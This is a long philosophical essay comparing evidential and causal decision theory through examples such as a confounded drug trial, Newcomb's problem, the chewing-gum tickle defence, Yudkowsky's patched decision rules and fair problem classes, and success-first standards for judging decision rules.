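The third step is correct, as the 1,000 invented records can illustrate. In the original story, people were sick or healthier beforehand, and doctors took this into account when deciding who got the drug. Now suppose the doctors decided by tossing a coin, and the drug made 80% of its takers sick, while only 20% of the others became sick. Every number in the table could be the same, but in this story the drug raises the chance of death from 20% to 33%, so nobody should take it.

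IlyaShpitser makes the point more abstractly in *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his comments on the discussion forum LessWrong. If A causes B and B causes C, the three variables can have the same statistics as if C causes B and B causes A. He was objecting to a claim that an EDT agent whose statistical beliefs fit some causal structure will make the same choices as a CDT agent who believes in that structure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the two structures correspond to very different beliefs once the model includes the agent's decision. If the decision sets A, and A causes B, which causes C, then the decision is evidence about C. But if A is only an effect of B, the decision can change A without being evidence about B or C.

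The same holds for the drug. In the coin-toss story, the patient should think she is 80% likely to be sick soon if she takes it and 20% likely if she refuses. In the original story, both probabilities should be 50% if her choice is independent of her health. Her probabilities about herself differ between the two stories even though the records are identical, so EDT gives her different advice. The second step therefore misdescribes EDT's input, because the A in P(S | A) is the agent's own act, which no row in the records describes.

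IlyaShpitser also objected that no decision theory in practical use puts the agent inside the graph like this. That may be true of statistical practice, where researchers usually want to know what a treatment does and leave the decision to somebody else. Christiano answered that most philosophical discussion of EDT and CDT relies on beliefs about how the agent's decision comes about. Newcomb's problem cannot be stated without such beliefs, since the predictor forecasts the agent's own choice.

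A critic can still fairly ask the defender where the patient got 50% in one story and 80% in the other. She worked them out by thinking about causes, without an algorithm. Whether this matters depends on what the first step means by "any decision problem". If the input is a story in ordinary language, no existing theory passes, because, as Schmidtz and Wright argue, somebody has to work out the states and causes before applying any formula. If the input is a decision problem in the usual sense, with its probabilities already included, EDT is an algorithm and applying it takes only arithmetic. The patient's circumstances enter as the values of a variable, much as a triangle's base and height enter the formula for its area.

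CDT also needs an input of this kind. The records fit both stories, so a causal theorist can't choose between them without finding out whether the patients were sick before they took the drug. In Newcomb's problem, the same CDT formula gives different answers depending on how a person draws the causal graph. In the usual graph, the agent's earlier disposition causes both its choice and the prediction. CDT deletes the arrow from disposition to choice and recommends taking both boxes. But some of CDT's supporters draw an arrow from the choice to the contents of the opaque box, because they think a perfect predictor is equivalent to causation running backwards in time. With that arrow, CDT recommends taking one box.

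The critics would do better to accept this and reply that CDT confines the judgement to one place. Once somebody has drawn the graph and supplied its probabilities, CDT's calculation is the same whatever the variables are called, whereas EDT seems to need further guidance. Take someone who wakes in a dark room with no clock. In the past, the later it was, the more likely she was to get up. Her boss gets up at seven, and she will be in trouble if the boss reaches work before her. The hour influences both her getting up and her boss's, just as a disposition influences both the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem, so the two graphs have the same shape. If EDT recommends taking one box because the million is then likely to be there, it seems that it must also recommend staying in bed because it is then likely to be early. EDT could apparently recommend both getting up and taking one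 box only if its advice depended on the graph's labels.

EDT can treat these cases differently, without relying on how they are labelled, if the probabilities differ. People who get up later in the morning usually do so because they have looked at a clock or feel rested. Someone who can't see a clock and has already noticed how rested she feels may learn nothing more about the hour from her own decision. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor is by stipulation reliable about the particular agent who is choosing.

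We could add that getting up remains a sign of the hour even after she has taken account of everything she has noticed. EDT would then tell her to stay in bed. A causal theorist would call this terrible advice, and may well be right, but EDT needed no outside help to give it. Objecting to what EDT recommends is different from objecting that it needs outside help to reach a recommendation. People in the HAART dispute often confuse the two objections.

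If defenders supply the probabilities, they could also pick whichever ones lead to a sensible act, and "EDT" would then have no definite meaning. The agent's other uses of her probabilities prevent this. A patient who claims that her choice is unrelated to her health should accept the same odds on a bet about her test results whether she takes the drug or refuses it. If she would want different odds, she doesn't have the probabilities she uses to justify taking the drug.

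### Total evidence and reference classes

Most philosophers accept some version of a *requirement of total evidence*. Kotzen describes it in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* as the requirement that we always update on our complete evidence, which often includes background information about how it was collected. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a coarse net and concludes that the sea contains no small creatures. Anyone who knows about the net will draw a more modest conclusion from the same catch.

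Doctors who treat mainly the sick are like the net. If the patient knows how they chose whom to treat, she should use this when she interprets the 33%, and EDT allows her to. *Egan and Agents* describes the core of EDT as taking account of one's total evidence, including any evidence one's own acts would provide. So she adds the supposition "I take the drug" to everything she already knows, and it may provide no new evidence about her health. For example, a test result that shows she is sick *screens off* her choice, meaning that once she has the result, the choice provides no further evidence about her health.

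Defenders of EDT sometimes ask us to suppose that half of the 1,000 records turned out to be about hamsters. Nobody would include those records when estimating a woman's chance of survival, and nobody thinks EDT requires it. So estimating P(death | I take the drug) doesn't require counting every record in which something received the drug. Hamsters are easy to exclude, but as a critic can point out, people who clean up records by intuition will miss subtler confounders. This is a good reason to use formal methods of causal inference when estimating the probabilities, but someone can use those methods to decide what to believe and still choose by EDT. The two theories would still disagree about Newcomb's problem even if everyone accepted the same causal graph and the same statistics.

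A patient belongs to many groups with different death rates, such as treated people, treated people who are sick, and treated people who are sick, are over fifty and live alone. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group's rate to apply to her the *reference class problem*. The members of a narrower group resemble her more closely, but there are fewer records of them, and the group of people who match her in every respect contains only her. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem affects people who think of probabilities as degrees of belief as well as those who define them as frequencies, because both need an account of which statistics to use.

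CDT also requires finding a suitable class. The adjusted figure of 22.5% is an average over a population in which half the people are sick, so it is the wrong figure for a patient from a healthier town. This requirement therefore can't be what makes EDT less general than CDT.

Reference classes do undermine one way of arguing from statistics to a choice. The blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* compares the argument that one-boxers end up wealthy with the advice that we should fly first class because the people who do so are rich. It points out that no decision theory recommends first class for that reason. A passenger who has looked at her bank balance already knows how rich she is, so buying the ticket gives her no new evidence about her wealth. This comparison is effective against anyone who defends one-boxing merely by citing one-boxers' winnings. It is less effective against EDT, because the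 agent in Newcomb's problem has nothing like a bank balance to check.

Perhaps the patient's reference class should contain only people who make decisions as she does. Suppose that all 1,000 patients don't know whether they are sick, follow EDT, and accept the full link between treatment and sickness. They all refuse the drug, each expecting a 20% chance of death. But half of them are sick, so 350 die. If they had all taken the drug, 225 would have died. The link they relied on came from doctors who had examined their patients, and it doesn't exist among people who all reason in this way. The group also provides no statistics about takers, since nobody takes the drug. An EDT agent who knows that the others are like her should therefore stop treating her refusal as a sign of health, and EDT then advises her to take the drug.

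This argument could prove too much. People who fall off cliffs while drunk weren't following EDT when they decided to drink. If an EDT agent may ignore a correlation because it came from people who decided differently, she could apparently ignore the danger of drinking near cliffs. The reply has to be that some correlations depend on how people decide and others don't. Alcohol impairs balance whatever led someone to drink it, and the drug lowers a sick person's risk from 60% to 40% whoever chose it. But the proportion of sick people among the treated depended on the doctors' decisions. To know which correlations will carry over to her own case, the agent needs to know something about mechanisms. Defenders of EDT should admit that, although its rule doesn't mention causes, an agent with no beliefs about causes would apply it badly.

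### Chewing gum and the tickle defence

In a well-known example similar to Nozick's choice between graduate school and baseball, a gene makes people like chewing gum and also causes throat abscesses, although chewing gum slightly protects against them. Someone who likes gum and doesn't know whether she has the gene should surely chew it, yet EDT appears to imply that she shouldn't.

The *tickle defence* generalises the reply that Nozick's man already knows how much scholarship attracts him. The gene can influence her choice only by giving her a desire for gum, and once she has noticed this desire (the "tickle"), chewing gives her no further evidence about the gene. The figures from the drug example can illustrate this. Suppose carriers of the gene have a 40% chance of an abscess if they chew and 60% if they don't, while other people have a 5% chance if they chew and 10% if they don't. Carriers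 make up 80% of people who feel a craving and 20% of those who don't. In the past, everyone with a craving chewed and nobody else did.

| | Chance of an abscess if she chews | Chance if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She feels a craving | 33% | 50% |
| She feels no craving | 12% | 20% |

The raw statistics compare chewers, at 33%, with people who don't chew, at 20%. The first figure is for people who had a craving and gave in to it, and the second is for people who had no craving. Neither group had a choice between 33% and 20%. Someone who has noticed her craving has to choose between 33% and 50%, so under EDT she should chew.

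The standard objection is that people don't always know what they want. The gene might work through a desire too faint to notice, or influence deliberation in a way that introspection can't detect. Chewing would then still be evidence of having the gene. A defender could restrict EDT to agents who know their own beliefs and desires perfectly, but few people do, and a theory of rational choice should apply to the rest of us too. This restriction would damage EDT's generality more than the HAART example does, because it would limit the theory itself, while the HAART problem concerns the quality of people's records.

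Defenders of EDT can partly answer the objection. If the gene moved a person's jaw whatever she decided, chewing wouldn't be one of her options. If it stopped her from comparing expected utilities, she wouldn't be following EDT, and neither would the carriers whose behaviour produced the statistics. The remaining possibility is that it influences her beliefs and desires, which she usually knows at least partly. As the threshold in the drug example showed, a correlation can become too weak to change EDT's recommendation long before it disappears. Still, the objection requires only one possible agent for whom the hidden correlation stays strong. Such an agent involves no contradiction, and EDT implies that she shouldn't chew.

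The defence is also a problem for anyone who likes EDT because it recommends taking one box. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem relied on an inclination that the agent can notice, then once the agent notices it, taking one box is no further evidence that the million is there, and EDT recommends taking both. Ellery Eells, who developed the most elaborate version of the tickle defence, welcomed this result. Others who use the defence against the chewing-gum case have to explain why it doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem.

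*Egan and Agents* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines, and scientists have discovered that a pre-migrainous state causes both chocolate eating and the migraine that follows. Price questions whether Coco, as the person making the choice, can have the conditional probabilities that lead EDT to advise against chocolate. The paper mostly grants that she has them and looks for the mistake elsewhere.

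Its diagnosis is that EDT compares options by relying on the evidence from both acts, although Coco can know in advance that one of them would mislead him. If he is in the pre-migrainous state, eating chocolate is good evidence of this, and abstaining would mislead him into thinking that he was well. If he isn't in that state, abstaining is good evidence that he is well, and eating would mislead him.

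In the paper's remedy, the agent considers a feature that matters to the outcome and is correlated with the acts but causally independent of them. She holds it fixed to test whether EDT would mislead her. If it would, she replaces the real conditional probabilities with fictive ones that are the same for each act. In the drug case, let *c* be the probability that the patient is sick, whichever act she supposes. Her chance of death is 5% + 35% × *c* if she takes the drug and 10% + 50% × *c* if she refuses, so she should take it whatever the value of *c*.

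An agent who always used equal probabilities would be close to following CDT, which the paper tries to avoid because of a case by Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. At present he thinks he probably isn't one. CDT recommends pressing, based on this present opinion. EDT recommends not pressing, based on the probability that he is a psychopath *given that he presses*. Egan thinks pressing is irrational, and the paper reports that philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly tended to agree in informal polls. In this case, the news that an act would bring seems to be exactly what the agent ought to consider.

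The revised theory therefore uses EDT's ordinary probabilities for Paul and fictive ones for Coco. Its test is a written rule that anyone could apply, so it partly meets the demand for an algorithm. But the agent has to know that the feature is causally independent of the choice, and the paper concedes that this brings in an aspect of CDT. The theory also treats one kind of situation specially, for an evidential reason that would apply equally to migraines, genes and drugs.

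## Rules with an exception for one kind of situation

An agent that strictly follows CDT could have a good reason to adopt CDT with an exception for Newcomb's problem, even though the exception looks like a patch. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a causal agent that can rewrite its own decision rule, as an artificial agent might, and that expects to meet the predictor. The agent can keep its rule or replace it with the patched one: "maximise causal expected utility, unless faced with Newcomb's problem, in which case take only the opaque box".

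### Before and after the prediction

If the agent rewrites itself before the predictor examines it, the rewrite changes the prediction. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time about either choice, an agent that keeps CDT can expect $101,000 and an agent that adopts the patched rule can expect $900,000. EDT gives the same figures for the two acts, but here they are *causal* expected values, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

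After the prediction, CDT recommends against rewriting the decision rule, because the rewrite can no longer affect what is in the box and would only cost the agent $1,000. An agent that first hears about the problem just after the prediction will therefore keep its old rule, while agreeing that it should have switched if it had heard before the prediction.

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one, and reflectively consistent otherwise. This applies even to agents that can't rewrite themselves, such as a person who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets being a two-boxer. An agent could avoid the regret by valuing causal reasoning so highly that no sum of money would tempt it to change, but Yudkowsky regards this consistency as trivial because the agent has just attached a huge utility to its own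 rule.

Causal theorists can accept that CDT is reflectively inconsistent here but deny that it matters. Yudkowsky quotes James Joyce's story of Rachel, who takes the extra thousand, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits she would like to be the type who refuses. Joyce argues that she is wishing for Irene's options, which included a million dollars, and that this doesn't commit her to thinking Irene chose well.

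Yudkowsky himself gives a case in which reflective inconsistency is not a fault. A superintelligence offers an agent box A, with $1,000, and box B, with $2,000. It will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box purely by alphabetical order, and it can read the agent's thoughts, so pretending won't work. An agent that can rewrite itself should add a clause to its rule telling it to take the alphabetically first box if it faces two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on 3 July 2109. The clause is well worth adopting, but nobody would include it in a theory of rational choice. Adopting a rule is an act with its own consequences, and someone can attach a threat or a bribe to it. So CDT recommends adopting the patched rule, but that is not enough to make it a correct criterion.

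Yudkowsky thinks Newcomb's problem differs from the alphabetical boxes because the predictor responds only to what an agent chooses, whatever algorithm produced the choice. This may well be a reason to count the problem against CDT, but it wouldn't show that the patched rule is the right replacement. Yudkowsky notes that the agent might prefer a third algorithm to both.

### Small changes to the problem

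The patched rule requires somebody to specify which situations count as Newcomb's problem. Suppose the clause applies only when there are two boxes, one with $1,000 in it and one that may hold $1,000,000. If the sums are $2,000 and $3,000,000, the clause doesn't apply, so the agent falls back on CDT and takes both boxes. It can expect $302,000, while an agent known to take one box could expect $2,700,000.

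The exception "take only the opaque box" also doesn't cover versions of the problem without boxes. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) repeats one by Joyce, in which a psychologist offers someone a thousand-dollar bill. He has already deposited $1,000,000 in their bank account if he predicted that they would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that they would accept. In another version, a button pays $1,000 when pressed, and a predictor has already paid a million dollars to anyone it expected not to press it. An agent with the patched rule accepts the bill and presses the button, although before the predictions it would have wanted to be an agent that did neither.

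The clause could instead be statistical, requiring the agent to take the lesser prize whenever people who take it usually turn out to have a million as well. This would cover boxes, bills and buttons, but also a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Each participant in a study drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive a million dollars, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive an extra thousand. In the past, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. These figures match Newcomb's problem, so under the statistical clause the agent would eat chocolate. But a causal agent that considers the study in advance would resolve to eat vanilla and collect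 the thousand, because its resolution won't affect which soda it receives.

A better clause would mention the predictor: when a reliable predictor has already rewarded agents that it expected to take the lesser prize, take the lesser prize. This leaves out the soda. However, it goes wrong if the visible box contains $900,000. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an agent that takes one box can expect $900,000, and an agent that takes both can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $900,000 = $1,000,000. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, T the visible sum and M the sum that may be in the opaque box. It pays to be an agent that takes one box only if

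*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × M + T, or *p* > 1/2 + T / 2M.

For the usual sums, this gives the threshold of 0.5005 that many of Gardner's readers calculated. When T is $900,000, the threshold is 0.95.

If we add this condition, then to apply the clause we calculate, for each option, what an agent gets on average if it is the sort of agent that chooses that option, including whatever it gets because somebody foresaw the choice. This calculation also works for the walker with the umbrella. Nobody rewards or punishes the walker for a predicted choice, so the calculation reduces to the ordinary causal one and gives 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. We therefore don't need to confine the calculation to a clause, and repairing the exception case by case has led us to a rule without an exception.

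### Reena and the date of the rewrite

Yudkowsky gives this rule to a character called Gloria. In problems where the payoffs depend only on what agents do or would choose, she works out what each way of choosing leads to and picks the best. Another character, Reena, follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can make resolutions and keep them. Suppose Reena learns that a problem like Newcomb's is coming but not which one. She can't resolve to take one box, since the problem may not involve boxes, but she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in her place. If she might also find herself in such a problem without warning, she can extend the resolution to every problem of this sort. Gloria and CDT agree about choices that nobody predicts, so Yudkowsky concludes that Reena has turned herself into Gloria.

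Reena's resolution is better than the patched rule, because she had to state it without knowing the details. But a strict causal agent wouldn't make it in quite this form. Suppose Reena expects to face ten Newcomb problems. The predictor has already filled the boxes or left them empty for three of these problems, and will examine her next week for the other seven.

| Reena's choice now | Seven later predictions | Three earlier predictions | Causal gain over keeping CDT |
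|---|---|---|---|
| Keep CDT | takes both boxes | takes both boxes | $0 |
| Resolve to take one box every time | +$799,000 each | −$1,000 each | $5,590,000 |
| Resolve to take one box only where the prediction comes later | +$799,000 each | takes both boxes | $5,593,000 |

CDT recommends the last resolution, under which Reena takes one box if the prediction is made after she resolves and still takes both if it was made earlier. This follows from Yudkowsky's own explanation of why nobody can persuade a committed causal agent once the predictor has left. By CDT's standard, it is then too late for any change of algorithm to help. So Reena becomes Gloria only if no predictor has acted yet.

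The relevant date is the last moment at which the resolution can affect the information the predictor uses. If the predictor will base next week's forecast on a brain scan it took yesterday, Reena is already too late.

Gloria could object that an accurate predictor will have foreseen Reena's resolution, so if Reena resolves to take one box every time, the three earlier boxes probably contain a million each. A causal theorist can agree, since the resolution would be good news about those boxes without having put anything in them. The two sides disagree about whether such news is a reason to make the resolution, just as they disagreed about whether it is a reason to take one box.

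The rule "take one box if the prediction came after 9 a.m. on 4 May" isn't universal in Hare's sense, because it contains a date. Writing "if the prediction came after the agent adopted this rule" instead fixes this. The new wording isn't a rigged description either, at least if CDT is correct, because adopting a rule can only affect what happens afterwards. By contrast, the clause in the alphabetical case named 3 July 2109 only because a superintelligence happened to make its threat about that morning.

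The dated rule is still an odd criterion of rational choice. Suppose two agents are standing in front of the boxes, with the same utilities and equal confidence that the million is there. Both adopted the dated rule on Monday, but the predictor examined one of them on Sunday and the other on Tuesday. Their available acts now have the same effects, and they face the same decision problem according to CDT, yet under the dated rule one should take both boxes and the other only one. The time of the examination mattered while it could still influence the prediction, but it now makes no difference to what either agent can achieve. A causal theorist should therefore regard the dated rule as a useful decision *procedure* and not as a criterion.

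Some philosophers want their standard for rules to settle which acts are rational. They have to say from what point in time an agent should evaluate a rule or plan, and Greene discusses three attempts. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan now if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, this recommends taking one box if the earlier time was before the prediction and two if it was after, and Gauthier doesn't say which to use. Edward McClennen used the time at which the agent actually made a resolution. An agent that learns about the predictor only when it sees the boxes has made no resolution, so on his view it should take both.

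Christopher Meacham avoided relying on actual resolutions. On his theory, agents follow the strategy they would have chosen for all decision problems at once, given their initial beliefs before they had any evidence. Greene objects that the choice of strategy can then depend arbitrarily on the date of the prediction. Suppose the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017. If agents evaluate strategies causally, the best one depends on whether they are located before or after that moment, and someone with no evidence has no clear opinion about what day it is. Greene calculates that, with a nearly perfect predictor, taking one box is best only if the agent gives more than a 0.001 probability to being located before the prediction. An agent that initially spread its probability evenly over 10,000 days would therefore take both boxes if the prediction happened on the fifth day and one box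 if it happened on the fiftieth, although the payoffs give no reason for the difference.

Greene's own causal approach doesn't entirely avoid the problem. He says that if the prediction was made before an agent was born, the agent's decision theory can't have influenced it, so the agent's winnings measure the success of whatever process produced the agent and not the agent's rationality. He suggests that functional decision theory, which is based on the output of the agent's decision function and doesn't rely on time or causation, might do better.

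### An exception that no reason supports

Another of Yudkowsky's characters, Abby, has a fault in her brain. Whenever she has exactly four options, she takes the one whose description comes first in the alphabet, and this feels to her like the only sensible choice. With any other number of options, she maximises expected utility. Suppose she can choose between a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000 and an 8% chance of $100. She takes the 90% chance, which is worth $9,000 on average. If somebody adds a fourth option, a 10% chance of $10, she switches to the 8% chance because "eight" comes before "fifty", "ninety" and "ten". Adding an option she doesn't choose makes her $8,992 poorer on average.

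Abby's rule has the same form as the patched rule. It is short and universal, and it gives an answer in every decision problem. If the patched rule is any better, it must be because there is a better reason for its exception. Nothing about having four options makes alphabetical order a good guide. There is a reason for the patched rule's exception, which is that the agent's choice of rule can influence the prediction. But this reason applies equally to the psychologist's bill and the button, which the exception doesn't cover. By contrast, restricting expected utility theory to problems that have a maximum excludes exactly the problems where the reason for the restriction applies.

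Abby can partly discover her own mistake. She finds it plausible that more options should never make a wise agent worse off, since an agent can always ignore a bad one, and she notices that her four-option principle conflicts with this. When she compares her current algorithm with a version that lacks the four-option clause, she has two options, so she maximises expected utility and deletes the clause. But if she compares four candidate algorithms, she picks whichever comes first in the alphabet, so someone who wants to help her should present some other number of candidates, such as two or five.

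Yudkowsky thinks CDT has a similar blind spot about choices that come after a prediction. A causal agent would also benefit from having fewer options, because it would get the million if somebody, before the predictor looked, removed its option of taking both boxes. Its mistake, if it is one, recurs when it considers changing its algorithm after the prediction, much as Abby's recurs when she considers four.

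The comparison seems unfair in one respect. CDT applies the same formula everywhere, with no separate clause about predictions, and a causal theorist can explain that a past prediction gets no weight because nothing the agent does now will alter it. One-boxers think this is a bad reason, but Abby can't give any reason for the number four.

### Sorting problems before solving them

If one exception can improve a theory, perhaps a theory could consist entirely of special treatments and a method for choosing among them. Wei Dai suggested something like this in a discussion of Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it to learn its forecast. The predictor can follow only agents with fairly simple algorithms, though it may still work out in general terms how a more complex agent would reason.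 An agent that first calculates the forecast, and then observes that the contents of the opaque box can't change, will take both boxes. A predictor that can work this out leaves the opaque box empty, whereas a much simpler agent that just takes one box gets the million.

*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* quotes a game that illustrates a similar point about bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human plays against an agent that can simulate her perfectly. She reasons that the agent will foresee whatever number she writes, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. The agent receives less than the human because it is better at predicting.

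Chris Leong, who started the discussion, suspected that a theory that did well on Agent Simulates Predictor would have to do badly elsewhere. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Dai replies that if one theory does well on problems like this and badly on others, and a second does the reverse, we can build a third that identifies which kind of problem it faces and applies the theory suited to it. So a theory that does well on both kinds ought to exist.

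Dai's argument resembles the construction of the table of best acts, and it also requires that the payoffs don't depend on the agent's rule. In Agent Simulates Predictor, they may depend on it. Suppose the predictor can follow algorithms of up to 1,000 lines and leaves the box empty for anything longer. A theory that takes one box might need 100 lines. Combined with a second theory of 600 lines and a sorting method of 500, it becomes an algorithm of 1,200 lines. This algorithm correctly identifies the problem, applies the right theory, takes one box and finds it empty. A shorter sorting method might avoid this, so Dai's conclusion could still be true, but his argument doesn't guarantee it.

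Uncertainty creates a further difficulty, even for problems in which length doesn't matter. Suppose an agent sees two boxes and gives probability *r* to the hypothesis that a predictor with 90% accuracy filled them. Otherwise, someone filled them by tossing a coin. If there is a predictor, being an agent that takes one box is worth $799,000 more on average. If there isn't, taking one box simply gives up $1,000. So it pays to be an agent that takes one box when

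*r* × $799,000 > (1 − *r*) × $1,000, or *r* > 1/800.

A method that sorts each problem into its more probable kind would treat the boxes as a coin-toss problem when *r* is 0.4, and the agent would take both. Taking both costs the agent an average of 0.4 × $799,000 − 0.6 × $1,000 = $319,000. A better method would weigh the kinds by their probabilities and stakes, which means calculating an expected value with the kinds of problem as states. That calculation would be the general theory, and the two sub-theories would only be ways of working out some of its numbers.

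Dai also suggests setting aside the search for a class of fair problems and looking for the theory with the best trade-offs on the problems that people and artificial agents will actually face. That would make average success the standard for judging theories.

### Standards that vary with the context

Afroogh (2021), in *A Contextualist Decision Theory*, questions the traditional view, which he calls *invariantism*, that the same principles of rational choice apply to all agents in all contexts. On his contextualist view, what counts as rational depends on the stakes and on how precise the agent needs to be. For example, a local shopkeeper can rationally expand her business on the advice of one marketing consultant. It would be irrational for Google's owners to do the same, because a company of that size needs a committee of specialists.

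Afroogh's first attempt at a counterexample to invariantism involves two lotteries. In one, a person has an equal chance of winning 20 units and losing 10, and in the other an equal chance of winning 20 million and losing 10 million. The second has a far higher expected value, but most people would sensibly prefer the first. Afroogh then withdraws the example. If the units are money, someone who dreads a ruinous loss can give it a very low utility, and expected utility theory will then recommend the first lottery as well. He holds that it is contradictory to call a decision instrumentally rational while denying that it maximises expected utility. He thinks context instead affects how demanding the agent's reasons and calculations have to be.

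At the end of his paper, Afroogh comes close to conceding the general rule. He asks why an agent should use a more exact theory in one context than in another, and answers that the shopkeeper and Google both use a simple estimate of expected utility to choose a method. For the shopkeeper, an exact analysis would take too much time and money. If, for example, a committee costs $100,000 and would raise the return on a plan by 1%, it is worth hiring when the plan would otherwise return more than $10 million. The shopkeeper and Google can both use this rule, and they get different answers because their numbers differ.

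Afroogh can reply that he never offered a rival to expected utility theory. He describes contextualism as an account of how people use the word "rational", and people may well use it more strictly when the stakes are high. But that usage is compatible with a general criterion. His examples concern procedures, such as how many advisers to consult, and nobody expects the same procedure to suit a shop and a multinational company.

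Context has a smaller role in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, which proposes a contextualist version of CDT. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then for someone to have chosen differently, either the distant past would have been different or something would have broken a law. Critics have used this to construct counterexamples to CDT. The paper keeps CDT's guiding idea, that the expected causal consequences of acts are what matter, and argues that the meaning of conditionals such as "if I did this, that would happen" depends on context. This leaves one rule in place, but the rule still needs an explanation of which reading of the conditionals suits which context. If that explanation were just a list of contexts with a reading for each, there would still be exceptions, but in the interpretation of the rule rather than in the rule itself.

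### Judging rules by average success

Greene's *success-first* approach judges decision theories by how well agents who use them do on average, controlling for luck and false beliefs. He thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary in the comparison. If the act varies and the prediction stays fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the agent's decision theory varies and the prediction changes with it, agents whose theory recommends one box do far better. He excludes cases that reward agents for holding a particular theory, just as a drug trial in which somebody poisoned everyone who took the medicine wouldn't count against the medicine.

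Greene takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "the best rule to be found, whatever its rationalization, is consequently a rational rule." In one of Schelling's examples, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Game theory seems to give no reason to prefer either word, and players who choose at random win half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads", so actual players win much more often. An agent that knows this will also say "heads" if it maximises expected utility, so it doesn't need a special rule for such games.

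The patched rule does seem to benefit from Schelling's standard. Suppose that a share *q* of an agent's choices are Newcomb problems with the usual sums and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In the rest, the agent can take $1,000 or nothing, and nobody predicts anything. CDT takes both boxes and takes the $1,000. A second rule, "always take less", takes one box and, in the simple choices, takes nothing. The patched rule takes one box and takes the $1,000. Their average payoffs per choice are:

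- CDT: *q* × $101,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000
- Always take less: *q* × $900,000
- The patched rule: *q* × $900,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000

"Always take less" beats CDT when *q* × $799,000 is greater than (1 − *q*) × $1,000, which happens once *q* exceeds 1/800.

| Share of Newcomb problems | CDT | Always take less | The patched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,100 | $900 | $1,899 |
| 1 in 800 | $1,125 | $1,125 | about $2,124 |
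| 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $9,000 | $9,990 |
| 1 in 2 | $51,000 | $450,000 | $450,500 |

An agent that turns down free money in 99 choices out of 100 can therefore be much richer than one that follows CDT. Nobody would conclude that turning down free money is rational. The agent loses $1,000 each time it does so, but the rare Newcomb problems are worth so much more that they outweigh these losses in the average. So the fact that one rule beats another on average doesn't show that everything it recommends is rational.

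The patched rule is harder to dismiss, because it beats both of the others whenever *q* is strictly between 0 and 1. It earns more than CDT in the Newcomb problems and more than "always take less" in the simple choices, so changing the proportions can't make it do worse than either. Its weakness shows only when we add another kind of problem. Suppose that 1% of choices involve the two boxes, 1% involve the psychologist's thousand-dollar bill with the same sums and accuracy, and 98% are simple. The patched rule now averages $10,990, because its clause doesn't cover the bill, while Gloria's rule averages $18,980. Greene makes a similar complaint about EDT, which does well in the usual Newcomb problem but recommends taking both boxes if the agent can see what is in them, so its followers tend to end up poor in a world with transparent boxes.

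However, a second clause for thousand-dollar bills would bring the patched rule up to $18,980 as well, and a third could deal with buttons. For any finite list of kinds of problem in which payoffs depend only on the agent's choices, enough clauses would match Gloria's average exactly, so success on the list can't distinguish her rule from the patched one. The rules will differ on kinds of problem that aren't on the list, where Gloria can calculate what to do and the patched agent falls back on CDT.

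To include the unlisted kinds in the average, a success-first theorist would have to decide how much weight to give each possible kind of problem. Greene's final formulation avoids this by considering one problem at a time, so that the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem. In Newcomb's problem, Gloria's rule, the patched rule and "always take less" all earn $900,000 and all recommend taking one box. This standard determines which act is rational there, but leaves the choice between the three rules open.

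## Problems in which only the agent's choices affect the payoff

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017) describes an offer of $10 to any agent that picks X over Y because X comes earlier in the alphabet. An agent that picks X for any other reason, such as wanting the money, gets nothing. An agent that always chooses alphabetically therefore earns more from this offer than one that maximises expected utility. If we judged decision theories by their winnings in every possible problem, the offer would count in favour of choosing alphabetically.

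Hardly anyone would accept that, and Greene's success-first approach already excludes such cases. Yudkowsky wants to judge theories only by *fair* problems, in which doing worse than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. He requires that the agent do worse systematically and foreseeably, so bad luck and surprises don't count. This only explains the purpose of the word "fair", because to use it as a test we would already need to know which agents are rational, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about that. A usable test has to depend on how agents come to receive their payoffs.

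### What the payoff may depend on

Yudkowsky uses an example about two vaccines to show that it isn't enough to check whether everyone who made the same choice in the past got the same payoff. Both vaccines make people sick for a while, and how long the illness lasts can depend on a person's genes.

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | sick for a week | sick for a month |
| Second genotype | sick for a week | sick for a day |

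Suppose nearly everyone so far has taken A, and the few who took B all happened to have the first genotype. In the records, everyone who took A was sick for a week and everyone who took B was sick for a month. The same choice always had the same result, so the problem passes the test. But someone who knows she has the second genotype would be foolish to take A.

The test also rejects problems it should accept. If Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, one in ten people who take one box will find it empty, even though the predictor followed the same rule for all of them.

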